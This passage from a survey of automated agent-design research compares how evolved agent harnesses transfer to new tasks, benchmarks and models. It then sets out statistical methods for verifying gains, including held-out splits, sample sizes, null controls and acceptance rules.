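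Unlike its rivals, ADIAS also searches the web once before the first round for public information about the benchmark, including common failures and useful strategies. Without this search, its score fell to 82.8% on the household tasks, still above the best rival, and to 61.0% in the crafting game, well below the best rival there. The search may find no such advice for a task that nobody has written about.

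In the same experiments, all four rival automated search methods produced agents that did worse than the handcrafted agent on customer-service tasks about returned goods. The handcrafted agent solved 75.0% of these tasks, while the others solved between 12.5% and 59.4%.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when general coding agents designed agents without a special search algorithm. Each model had 12 or 24 hours to write an agent for one of five fields: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, competitive programming, software repair and command-line work. The model could score its drafts on a development set, and a separate program then ran the finished agent on hidden tasks. Averaged over three runs, only 5 of the 39 model-field combinations beat the human baseline, two of them by about one percentage point or less. The clearest success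 was Claude Opus 4.7's agent for command-line work, which scored 39.3% against the baseline's 32.6%.

The human baseline was not always strong. For mathematics, science and programming puzzles, it appears to be a minimal agent with standard prompts. Results varied greatly between runs. Kimi-K2.5's three mathematics agents solved 32%, 70% and 3% of the problems, and a third of all combinations had a standard deviation above 10 points. Some agents scored zero because they hadn't saved partial answers when time ran out.

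Lu and colleagues report that weak runs often settled on a minimal agent and stopped, or kept repairing small errors in a flawed approach instead of changing it. This is premature convergence, although they describe it from reading the runs and did not measure it. The number of evaluations a model requested had little relation to its final score, while longer runs with longer pauses between evaluations tended to score higher. The models in this test are no longer the strongest, and Ursekar and colleagues found that newer releases generally make better meta agents.

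### How far a gain carries

Held-out tests differ in how much they change between search and test. The more they change, the fewer explanations remain for a gain.

| What is new in the test | What could still explain a gain |
|---|---|
| Individual tasks | habits that suit one benchmark's task types, format or grading |
| Type of task | habits that suit the format or grading |
| Benchmark, in the same field | skills that matter only in that field, such as editing code |
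| Field | a better general approach, or more computing per task |

The tests are ranked by how general a claim they support. A company that wants an agent only for its own support requests needs just the first kind of evidence, because a failure in another field would not matter to it.

Testing on new task types can reverse a ranking based on familiar types. In another experiment with ADIAS, every method designed agents using only household tasks in which the agent cleans an object and puts it somewhere. The developers then tested the agents on 30 new tasks of that type and on 134 tasks of all types.

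| Agent | Clean and place | All task types |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 76.7 | 70.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 83.3 | 59.7 |
| Hyperagents | 83.3 | 69.4 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 60.0 | 78.4 |
| ADIAS | 86.7 | 94.0 |

Meta-Harness beat the handcrafted agent by nearly 7 points on the familiar type of task but trailed it by 11 points on the full range. The lead amounts to only two of 30 tasks, but the deficit is large enough to matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better in a similar test. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues restricted the search mostly to Python tasks, the resulting agent did about as well in other programming languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

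Results on new benchmarks are mixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. A harness that *DarwinX* (2026) evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for a reference agent. *MemoHarness* reports gains of 3 to 6 points on three outside test suites for its Terminal-Bench harness, but describes transfer overall as selective.

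Other evolved harnesses score lower than the starting agent on a new benchmark. *Harmony Harness* tested agents on two secure-coding benchmarks, evolving them on one and testing them on the other. Meta-Harness fell below the starting agent in both directions, from 42.9% to 39.3% on one benchmark and from 46.7% to 36.7% on the other. The paper's own system, which stores general improvements separately from benchmark-specific fixes and carries over only the general ones, scored 57.1% and 70.0% in the same tests.

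In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss with a much stronger agent. They evolved harnesses for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 100 tasks from one software benchmark, then tested them on 113 tasks from another, DeepSWE, with three runs each. The starting harness solved 73.2%. The harness evolved with Meta-Harness solved 69.0%, and those evolved with two other methods, including Self-Harness, solved 73.5%.

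Xia and colleagues' own method, TransHarness, reached 76.4%. It adds advice that appears only in certain situations, such as a reminder to check the requirements once the tests pass, and discards advice that would appear in almost every run. A gain of 3.2 points on 113 tasks could be chance, but across three models, two harnesses per model and two target benchmarks, the score rose in all 12 cases, by 3.5 points on average.

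Evolved agent designs are least likely to bring gains in a new field. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evolved a harness on three research tasks about making computer systems faster. The gain was 0.12 on those tasks, 0.06 on other tasks in the same family, and 0.03 on that family with a different model. There was no clear gain on unrelated families.

Hyperagents reports that the ability to design agents carried over to a new task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took systems that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The task-solving agents scored a median of zero on the new task. When the evolved meta agents had 50 attempts to write new graders, their best graders reached a median accuracy of 0.63, while the original meta agent's best graders stayed at zero. Transferring the evolved meta agent alone gave a gain of 0.62,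 and transferring the task-solving agent alone gave 0.10. The changes that evolved in the meta agents included tracking scores across versions and keeping notes on what had worked.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, as the paper-review scores did, because the starting grader scored zero for answering in the wrong format. A full 200-iteration search from scratch, with a modifiable meta agent, reached 0.61. The same search starting from the transferred system reached 0.64, which is not significantly better. The evolved meta agents seem to have saved time more than they raised the final score.

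Testing an evolved agent with a new model is different from testing it on unseen tasks, because the search may have already used the tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. But the search had used scores on 200 SWE-bench tasks to assess its leading agents, so this result shows that the design doesn't depend on one model's quirks, not that it works on unseen tasks. SelfSearch avoids this problem because it uses no benchmark tasks during its search. When Yang and colleagues swapped agents between GPT and DeepSeek models, all four agents beat the starting agent, by 1.6 to 4.2 points on 120 tasks. Ursekar and colleagues tested their evolved harnesses on two new models per benchmark and found that the harnesses kept only part of their gain.

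### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks the starting agent already solves. Xia and colleagues express the gain on new tasks as:

gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q

The same edits can greatly improve a weak agent's score without improving a strong agent's. Suppose a new design solves 40% of the tasks that the starting agent fails, but fails 10% of the tasks that the starting agent solves. If the starting agent solves 20% of all tasks, the score rises by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 30 percentage points. If it solves 80%, the gain is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1, which is zero.

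Xia and colleagues' measurements on DeepSWE fit this account. Meta-Harness and TransHarness gained about the same amount by solving tasks the starting agent had failed (12.7 and 13.0 points). But Meta-Harness lost 16.8 points by failing tasks the starting agent had solved, while TransHarness lost only 9.7. Some of these changes are random for both methods, since two runs of the same agent also differ.

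Headroom also helps explain why Polyglot searches that began at 14% succeeded while the Terminal-Bench search that began at 63% did not. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 mini failed nearly half of the Terminal-Bench tasks and still gained nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench depends little on the harness, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that a model can solve at all. That may be true of their models, but it isn't true of the model that Ursekar and colleagues used, which scored between 24% and 61% on the earlier version of the benchmark, depending on the harness.

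Gains also depend on the quality of the starting design. Ursekar and colleagues found that meta agents improved weak harnesses far more than strong ones. Hyperagents reports the same contrast in mathematics grading. A search that began with the failing grader gained 0.61, while one that began with an expert-made grader and a transferred meta agent gained 0.03, from 0.67 to 0.70, and 0.04 on the full benchmark. Many early gains are repairs any engineer would make, such as answering in the right format or editing single lines instead of whole files. These carry over to new tasks because every task needs them.

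The number and variety of tasks seem to matter most once the easy repairs are done. TransHarness lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points with 25 source tasks and by 2.4 with 50, but raised it by 1.2 with 75 and by 3.2 with 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine succeeded with 50 tasks, but it started from an agent with obvious faults. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work for several kinds of task.

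Feedback is the hardest factor to judge. A Terminal-Bench task ends in a pass or a fail, while a game responds to every action, so the agent can see within minutes whether a new tool works. This richer feedback probably contributed to the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, but the games also left more room for improvement, and the agents had to succeed only in the game they were adapting to. Wang and colleagues changed all three factors at once, so their results don't isolate the effect of the feedback.

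## How should an experiment be set up to show that a gain is real?

To show that a gain is real, researchers need to test the final design on tasks that had no influence on the search, score the starting design on the same tasks, and repeat the whole search several times. They also need to compare the search with a simpler method given the same budget, and to run a control in which no improvement is possible. The main obstacle is often the number of test tasks, because reliably detecting a three-point gain can take almost 900 tasks.

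### Dividing the tasks

Suppose a team has 1,250 tasks for a coding agent and wants to know whether an agent designer can improve it. Each search will try 30 candidates. The team could divide the tasks like this:

| Set | Tasks | What the meta agent sees | What the results affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 100 | full records of failed runs | the next proposals |
| Selection | 200 | nothing | which candidates stay, and the final choice |
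| Audit | 64 | nothing | nothing during the search |
| Test | 886 | nothing | nothing until the search is over |

The test set stays fixed throughout the experiment. The team reshuffles the other 364 tasks for each new search, so that one lucky selection set can't affect every result.

Tasks with different numbers can still have the same content. Hu and Tang found 12 questions in their TREC test set whose exact text also appeared among the tasks available for the search. Removing them barely changed the results, but the overlap can be larger in agent design, because many coding tasks come from the same software project. To claim that its agent works on new projects, the team has to keep all tasks from one project in the same set.

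In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026), a language model controlled a simulated robot arm and could rewrite parts of its own harness. The held-out tasks required sequences of skills that were absent from the tasks used for improvement, so moving the same blocks to new positions did not count as a new task.

### One choice before the test

Before the first search, the team writes down how it will choose the final design, how many searches it will run, and which comparison will decide the result. When a search ends, the team picks one design by its selection score. It runs that design and the starting design on the test tasks only after making this choice, with the same model version, tools and time limits for both. If the team improves the design after seeing the test results, the test tasks have become selection tasks, and the team needs new test tasks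 for its next claim.

Researchers shouldn't choose the starting design by its test score either, because a design that scored well by luck would make later gains look too small. When Hu and Tang restarted their loop from a competent instruction, they therefore decided in advance which earlier run the instruction would come from.

Yang and Xu's experiment shows why criteria should be set before the runs begin, since without its safety criterion a higher score could easily have become the main finding. Harnesses from five improvement runs passed 18 to 42 more of 99 held-out episodes than the starting harness. The system then rewrote the method text that guides its improvements, and the researchers compared the old and new methods in three fresh runs each. The new method's harnesses scored higher, but the runs varied too much to establish an advantage. The new method's harnesses also let the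 arm touch the table in two held-out episodes, which violated the safety criterion.

### How many test tasks are enough?

The team compares the two designs task by task, so only the tasks that exactly one design solves affect the result. For q, the share of tasks that exactly one design solves, Δ, the true gain, and n test tasks:

standard error of the measured gain = √((q − Δ²) / n)

Suppose the old and new designs disagree on 10% of tasks. With 64 test tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about √(0.10 / 64), or 4 points. A true gain of 3 points would mean the new design solves 6.5% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 3.5% that the old one solves. In 64 tasks, that is about four wins and two losses, which could easily happen by chance.

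To detect the gain in 80% of such experiments, using the usual 5% significance level, the team needs:

n = 7.85 × (q − Δ²) / Δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 3-point gain and 10% disagreement, n is about 870. The expected result is about 57 wins and 30 losses.

| True gain | Same tasks, 10% disagreement | Same tasks, 20% disagreement | Different tasks for each design |
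|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 4,350 each |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,560 each |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 390 each |

The last column assumes a starting design that solves half the tasks. It shows how many tasks the paired comparison saves by ensuring that neither design gets an easier set.

An experiment needs more tasks or repeated runs when an agent's behaviour varies between attempts. If an agent solves half its tasks 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time, then across two runs it will, on average, succeed in one and fail in the other on 32% of tasks.

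Many agent benchmarks are far too small to reliably detect a three-point gain. Terminal-Bench 2, for example, has 89 tasks. If the old and new designs get different results on 20% of them, the true gain has to be about 13 points for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A team with a small benchmark can still report the gain with its confidence interval, but a measured gain near zero doesn't show that the new design is no better.

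### Repeating the whole search

Even a perfect measurement of one design says little about what the next search will produce. Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the performance of one winning candidate from the average performance of whatever a search procedure returns. A company that wants to deploy one particular agent can test that agent. Someone who claims that a search method produces better agents has to repeat the search, and the variation between searches adds to the uncertainty:

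(standard error of the average gain)² ≈ (variance between searches) / (number of searches) + (variance per task) / (number of test tasks)

Suppose the true gains vary between searches with a standard deviation of 4 points. With five searches, the first term is 16 / 5, or 3.2. With 886 test tasks and 10% disagreement, the second is about 1.1. The terms add up to 4.3, so the standard error is about 2.1 points, and the team would probably fail to detect an average gain of 3 points. Unlimited test tasks would only reduce the error to 1.8 points, while twenty searches would reduce it to 1.4. The ADIAS intervals leave out the first term, which measures the variation between searches.

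The team should report the results of all five searches. If it wants to deploy only one design, it has to choose by selection scores or by scores on fresh tasks, because picking the best test score would bring back the winner's curse.

The order of tasks can also change the result. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested web agents that write lessons after each task and consult them in later ones. In the usual order on WebArena, the ReasoningBank system raised the success rate by 1.5 points, from 54.8% to 56.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the same method scored 4.5 points below an agent without memory. The usual order starts with easier tasks. The agent without memory solved about 75% of tasks at the beginning but less than 40% after task 150.

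Early accidents also made the runs less alike. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated distances with a formula for straight-line distance on a globe. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the trick. The earlier it saved the trick, the more often it used it later. Across two memory methods and 12 groups of tasks, the spread between runs increased in 17 of 24 cases. These agents collected advice rather than searching over designs, but a meta agent that edits a design after each batch of failures could be just as sensitive to which failures come first. The team should therefore shuffle the feedback tasks for every search.

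### A baseline with the same budget

A comparison with the starting design can show that the search found something better, but not that the archive or the reflection helped. To test that, the team needs to compare the full search with a simpler one that uses the same model, number of candidates, selection tasks and feedback. In one simpler version, the meta agent writes all 30 candidates from the starting design without seeing what it has already tried. In another, it always edits the best design so far. If the archive-based search does no better than these, the team has no evidence that the archive helped.

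Experiments with the same number of task runs can still differ in other ways. In Hu and Tang's GEPA runs, for example, a larger validation set allowed far fewer rewrites. Researchers who match one measure of resource use should also report the others, including tokens and running time.

The finished designs also need similar budgets. If the new design makes five attempts at each task, a fair comparison gives the starting design five attempts and the same method of choosing among them. Wang and colleagues found that simply repeating attempts was a strong alternative to evolving the harness on Terminal-Bench.

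A limit on the agent's budget can make a gain possible. Yang and Xu allowed 14 requests to the language model per episode, and the improved harnesses needed 14% to 26% fewer requests than the starting one. Much of what the robot agent had learned was to finish before the requests ran out. This skill is useful, but the gain might shrink under a higher limit, so a team should state its limit and ideally test a second one.

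### A control in which nothing can improve

The team can also run the whole experiment with the meta agent replaced by a program that always returns an exact copy of the starting design. Any gain in this control comes from noise or a fault in the procedure.

Suppose the starting agent again solves half its tasks 80% of the time and the rest 20%. On 200 selection tasks, the standard error from variation between its attempts is √(0.16 / 200), or 2.8 points. The best of 30 copies will score about 2.04 standard errors above their average, so the search will appear to gain 5.8 points. With only 50 selection tasks, it will appear to gain 11.5. The average gain on the test tasks should be zero. If it clearly isn't, the procedure treats the starting design and the candidates differently. Real candidates also fail on different tasks, which adds another source of luck, so the control gives a lower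 limit on how far luck can raise the winning score.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a control of this kind to study models that train on their own answers, putting an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained models. On 200 mathematics problems with one answer each, the untrained copy seemed to learn 6 problems and forget 9 between two evaluations. The model always chose its most likely next word, which should make its answers repeatable, but servers process requests in batches, and the batching can change an answer. Between two runs, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when the server processed 64 requests at a time, and 4 changed when it processed one at a time.

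Measuring the control only once can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues examined a common test in which training counts as adding a new ability if the original model fails a problem in all 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. By this test, an untrained copy of the original model gained 7 of 25 competition problems. Each gain rested on a single correct answer, and requiring two correct answers reduced the false gains to zero in this comparison.

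But the researchers had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, because every training experiment began with one. Across all 110 ordered pairs of these evaluations, the stricter test still found false gains on an average of 5.8% of the eligible problems, and on 13.6% in the worst pair. One self-training method had gained 4.8%, which is within that noise. The researchers therefore pooled all the evaluations of the untrained model and tested each problem statistically against the pool. An agent-design team running several searches can do something similar by evaluating the starting design again in each one.

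A control with a known improvement checks for the opposite error, where an experiment is so strict that it misses real gains. ZayxShawn built such a control by adding a harmful instruction to an agent's prompt, so the search could improve the agent by removing it. A search that misses such a large improvement is unlikely to find subtler ones.

### A small audit during the search

Running almost 900 test tasks after every change would be expensive, and the team would be tempted to act on the results. A small audit is a cheaper way to check the loop's reported progress. The team runs the starting and current designs on tasks the search never uses, and doesn't let the results influence the search.

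Hu and Tang calculated how accurate such audits would have been in 151 of their runs with 16 selection tasks. The average true gain was 6.2 points. "Typical error" in the table is the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra task runs | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection scores, corrected for the winner's curse | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
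| Audit with 16 tasks | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 tasks | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 tasks | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-task audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error by almost two-thirds. It took 128 task runs, a tenth of the 1,280 planned for scoring candidates. The statistical correction needed no extra task runs and removed most of the average bias, but on individual tasks it could still be off by 6 to 9 points on average.

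A typical error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average gain, so a 64-task audit can reveal a badly inflated score but can't confirm a small improvement. The audit is also less useful when the selection set is large. With 256 selection tasks, the selection scores had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-task audit. But unlike the selection scores, the audit is unbiased, so its errors tend to average out over searches with different audit tasks.

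### Stricter rules for accepting changes

One response to inflated scores is to require more evidence before a candidate replaces the incumbent. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with several stricter rules.

McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two designs solves. If the designs are equally good, each is equally likely to win any such task. With five such tasks, the candidate would win them all with a probability of 1 in 32, or 3%, which passes at the 5% level. With four, the probability is 6%, which doesn't pass. If the designs disagree on 10% of 16 tasks, only one or two tasks count, so the candidate can't pass.

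**Select-then-confirm** picks the best candidate on half of the selection tasks and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The confirmation is fairer, but each step has half as many tasks.

**A Bayesian threshold** uses experience of how good proposals usually are. If μ is the average true gain of a proposal, s the standard deviation of the true gains, and e the standard error of a measured gain, then in the simplest version a candidate has to score more than this above the incumbent:

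threshold = −μ × e² / s²

Suppose the average proposal is 5 points worse than the incumbent (μ = −5), the true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points (s = 5), and the designs disagree on 10% of tasks. With 16 tasks, the error variance e² is about 62.5 and the threshold is 12.5 points. With 64 tasks, the threshold falls to about 3 points. In practice, μ and s come from a pilot run with a large evaluation set.

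**PACE**, ZayxShawn's rule, starts the program with a wealth of 1. On each task where the two designs get different results, the program bets half its current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The program accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The program can therefore check after every task and stop early without increasing the risk of a false acceptance.

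The limit applies to each candidate separately, so PACE could still accept five out of 100 useless candidates on average. Hu and Tang also point out that the guarantee doesn't hold if the loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same tasks, or reuses tasks that shaped the incumbent.

ZayxShawn's own results favour PACE. With the harmful instruction planted in the prompt, greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement on separate tasks. PACE made only the one useful change. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points, give or take 4, in all five runs, while greedy acceptance gained 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. PACE also needed about 18% fewer task runs. When no large improvement was available, PACE accepted less than one change per run, while greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21.

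These tests suit a strict rule because the available gain was either very large or close to zero. When ZayxShawn planted a milder handicap worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and greedy acceptance recovered all 18. Smaller gains are much harder to detect. With a true gain of 5 points and 10% disagreement, PACE would need roughly 230 tasks on average, but the experiments used 40.

Hu and Tang tested the rules on more ordinary gains. The second column below gives the average change in held-out accuracy from one decision with 16 fresh tasks. The other columns compare whole runs against greedy acceptance, averaged over four combinations of model and task.

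| Rule | One decision, 16 tasks | Whole run, 16 tasks | Whole run, 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.5 | | |
| McNemar's test | +0.1 | −5.1 | −1.6 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Bayesian threshold | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| PACE | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

In single decisions, every stricter rule avoided the loss from greedy acceptance, mainly by accepting fewer changes. Over whole runs, however, none of them beat greedy acceptance on average. Select-then-confirm and the Bayesian threshold with 16 tasks scored lower, but the differences were not statistically significant, so these rules may be no worse than greedy acceptance. In three small exploratory runs on TREC with 16 tasks, a betting test similar to PACE accepted no changes, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points.

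Missed improvements explain much of the difference. On TREC, where large gains were available, McNemar's test with 16 tasks lost 7 to 12 points by rejecting good rewrites. On Banking77, where little improvement was possible, rejecting every rewrite lost no points. Lock-in may also have protected greedy acceptance from harmful changes in the whole runs, which reused their tasks, but not in the single decisions, which used fresh tasks. The Bayesian threshold also depends on its pilot, and it did worst on GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run.

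A strict rule still makes sense if each change is risky or expensive, for example when a deployed agent modifies itself. In an offline search, adding selection tasks is safer than making the rule stricter, as long as enough budget remains for finding candidates. With either rule, the final gain has to be shown on the test set.

### Reporting a score when tasks are scarce

A team with only a few hundred tasks may not have enough for both a large selection set and a large test set. SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses one pool of tasks for both the last round of selection and the final report. The search must first end with a fixed shortlist of candidates, and the pool must contain no tasks from the search.

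SIREN splits the pool in half at random. It uses the candidates' scores on one half to weight the candidates, then applies those weights to their scores on the other half to estimate performance. It averages the estimates from ten different splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores, without repeating the search.

Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN's estimate with the winner's score on the whole pool, using mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Averaged over 11 models and several budgets, the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, and SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of that value.

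Most of that difference probably comes from how the reference value is defined rather than from the winner's curse. The reference is the expected score under SIREN's own weights, which are almost equal in the main experiments. If two candidates score 60% and 50%, for example, their weights are 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and a winner that is truly better than average will exceed it. Another method in the same study gives a fairer comparison. It picks a single winner on one half of the pool and scores it on the other half, again over repeated splits. The ordinary winner's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from this method.

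For a team that will deploy one design, these repeated splits with a single winner are more relevant than nearly equal weights. With either method, the interval covers only the completed search, so it can't replace further searches.

### What to record

A program that saves only the winning design discards most of the information needed to diagnose a stalled search.

| Record | What it helps to find out |
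|---|---|
| Every candidate's code, parent and design principle | whether the search narrowed to variants of one idea |
| Results on each task, for every candidate | whether two designs really differ, and how much luck affects the scores |
| Task runs, tokens and time spent before each new best score | how long the plateau lasted, and how methods compare at equal cost |
| Repeated scores of the incumbent | whether a lucky score is blocking better candidates |
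| Crashes, time-outs and cut-off answers | whether a promising idea failed for a technical reason |
| Audit scores over time | whether rising selection scores reflect real progress |

Someone has to label each candidate's design principle, preferably without seeing the scores. Without these labels, readers can't tell from the log whether the search has collapsed in the way *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* describes, in which new candidates keep using the same principles.

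The cost record shows when a search stopped being useful. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes a run on a question-answering benchmark that improved for the first few rounds, then levelled off, but continued to round 40 because its budget was fixed in advance. Detailed logs also allow unplanned comparisons. Hu and Tang lost the saved states of some GEPA runs when they gave up their servers, but the logs were complete enough to work out which program each run would have returned after 1,000 metric calls.

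Technical failures need to be recorded separately from scores because they can reverse a result. In Xu and colleagues' study, a fixed limit on answer length made the most effective training method look like the most harmful one, because the method had changed how the model wrote its answers. A time limit could similarly lower the score of an agent design that reasons for longer. If the log contains only the low score, the meta agent may drop the design, and the researchers may conclude that the search can no longer find good designs.
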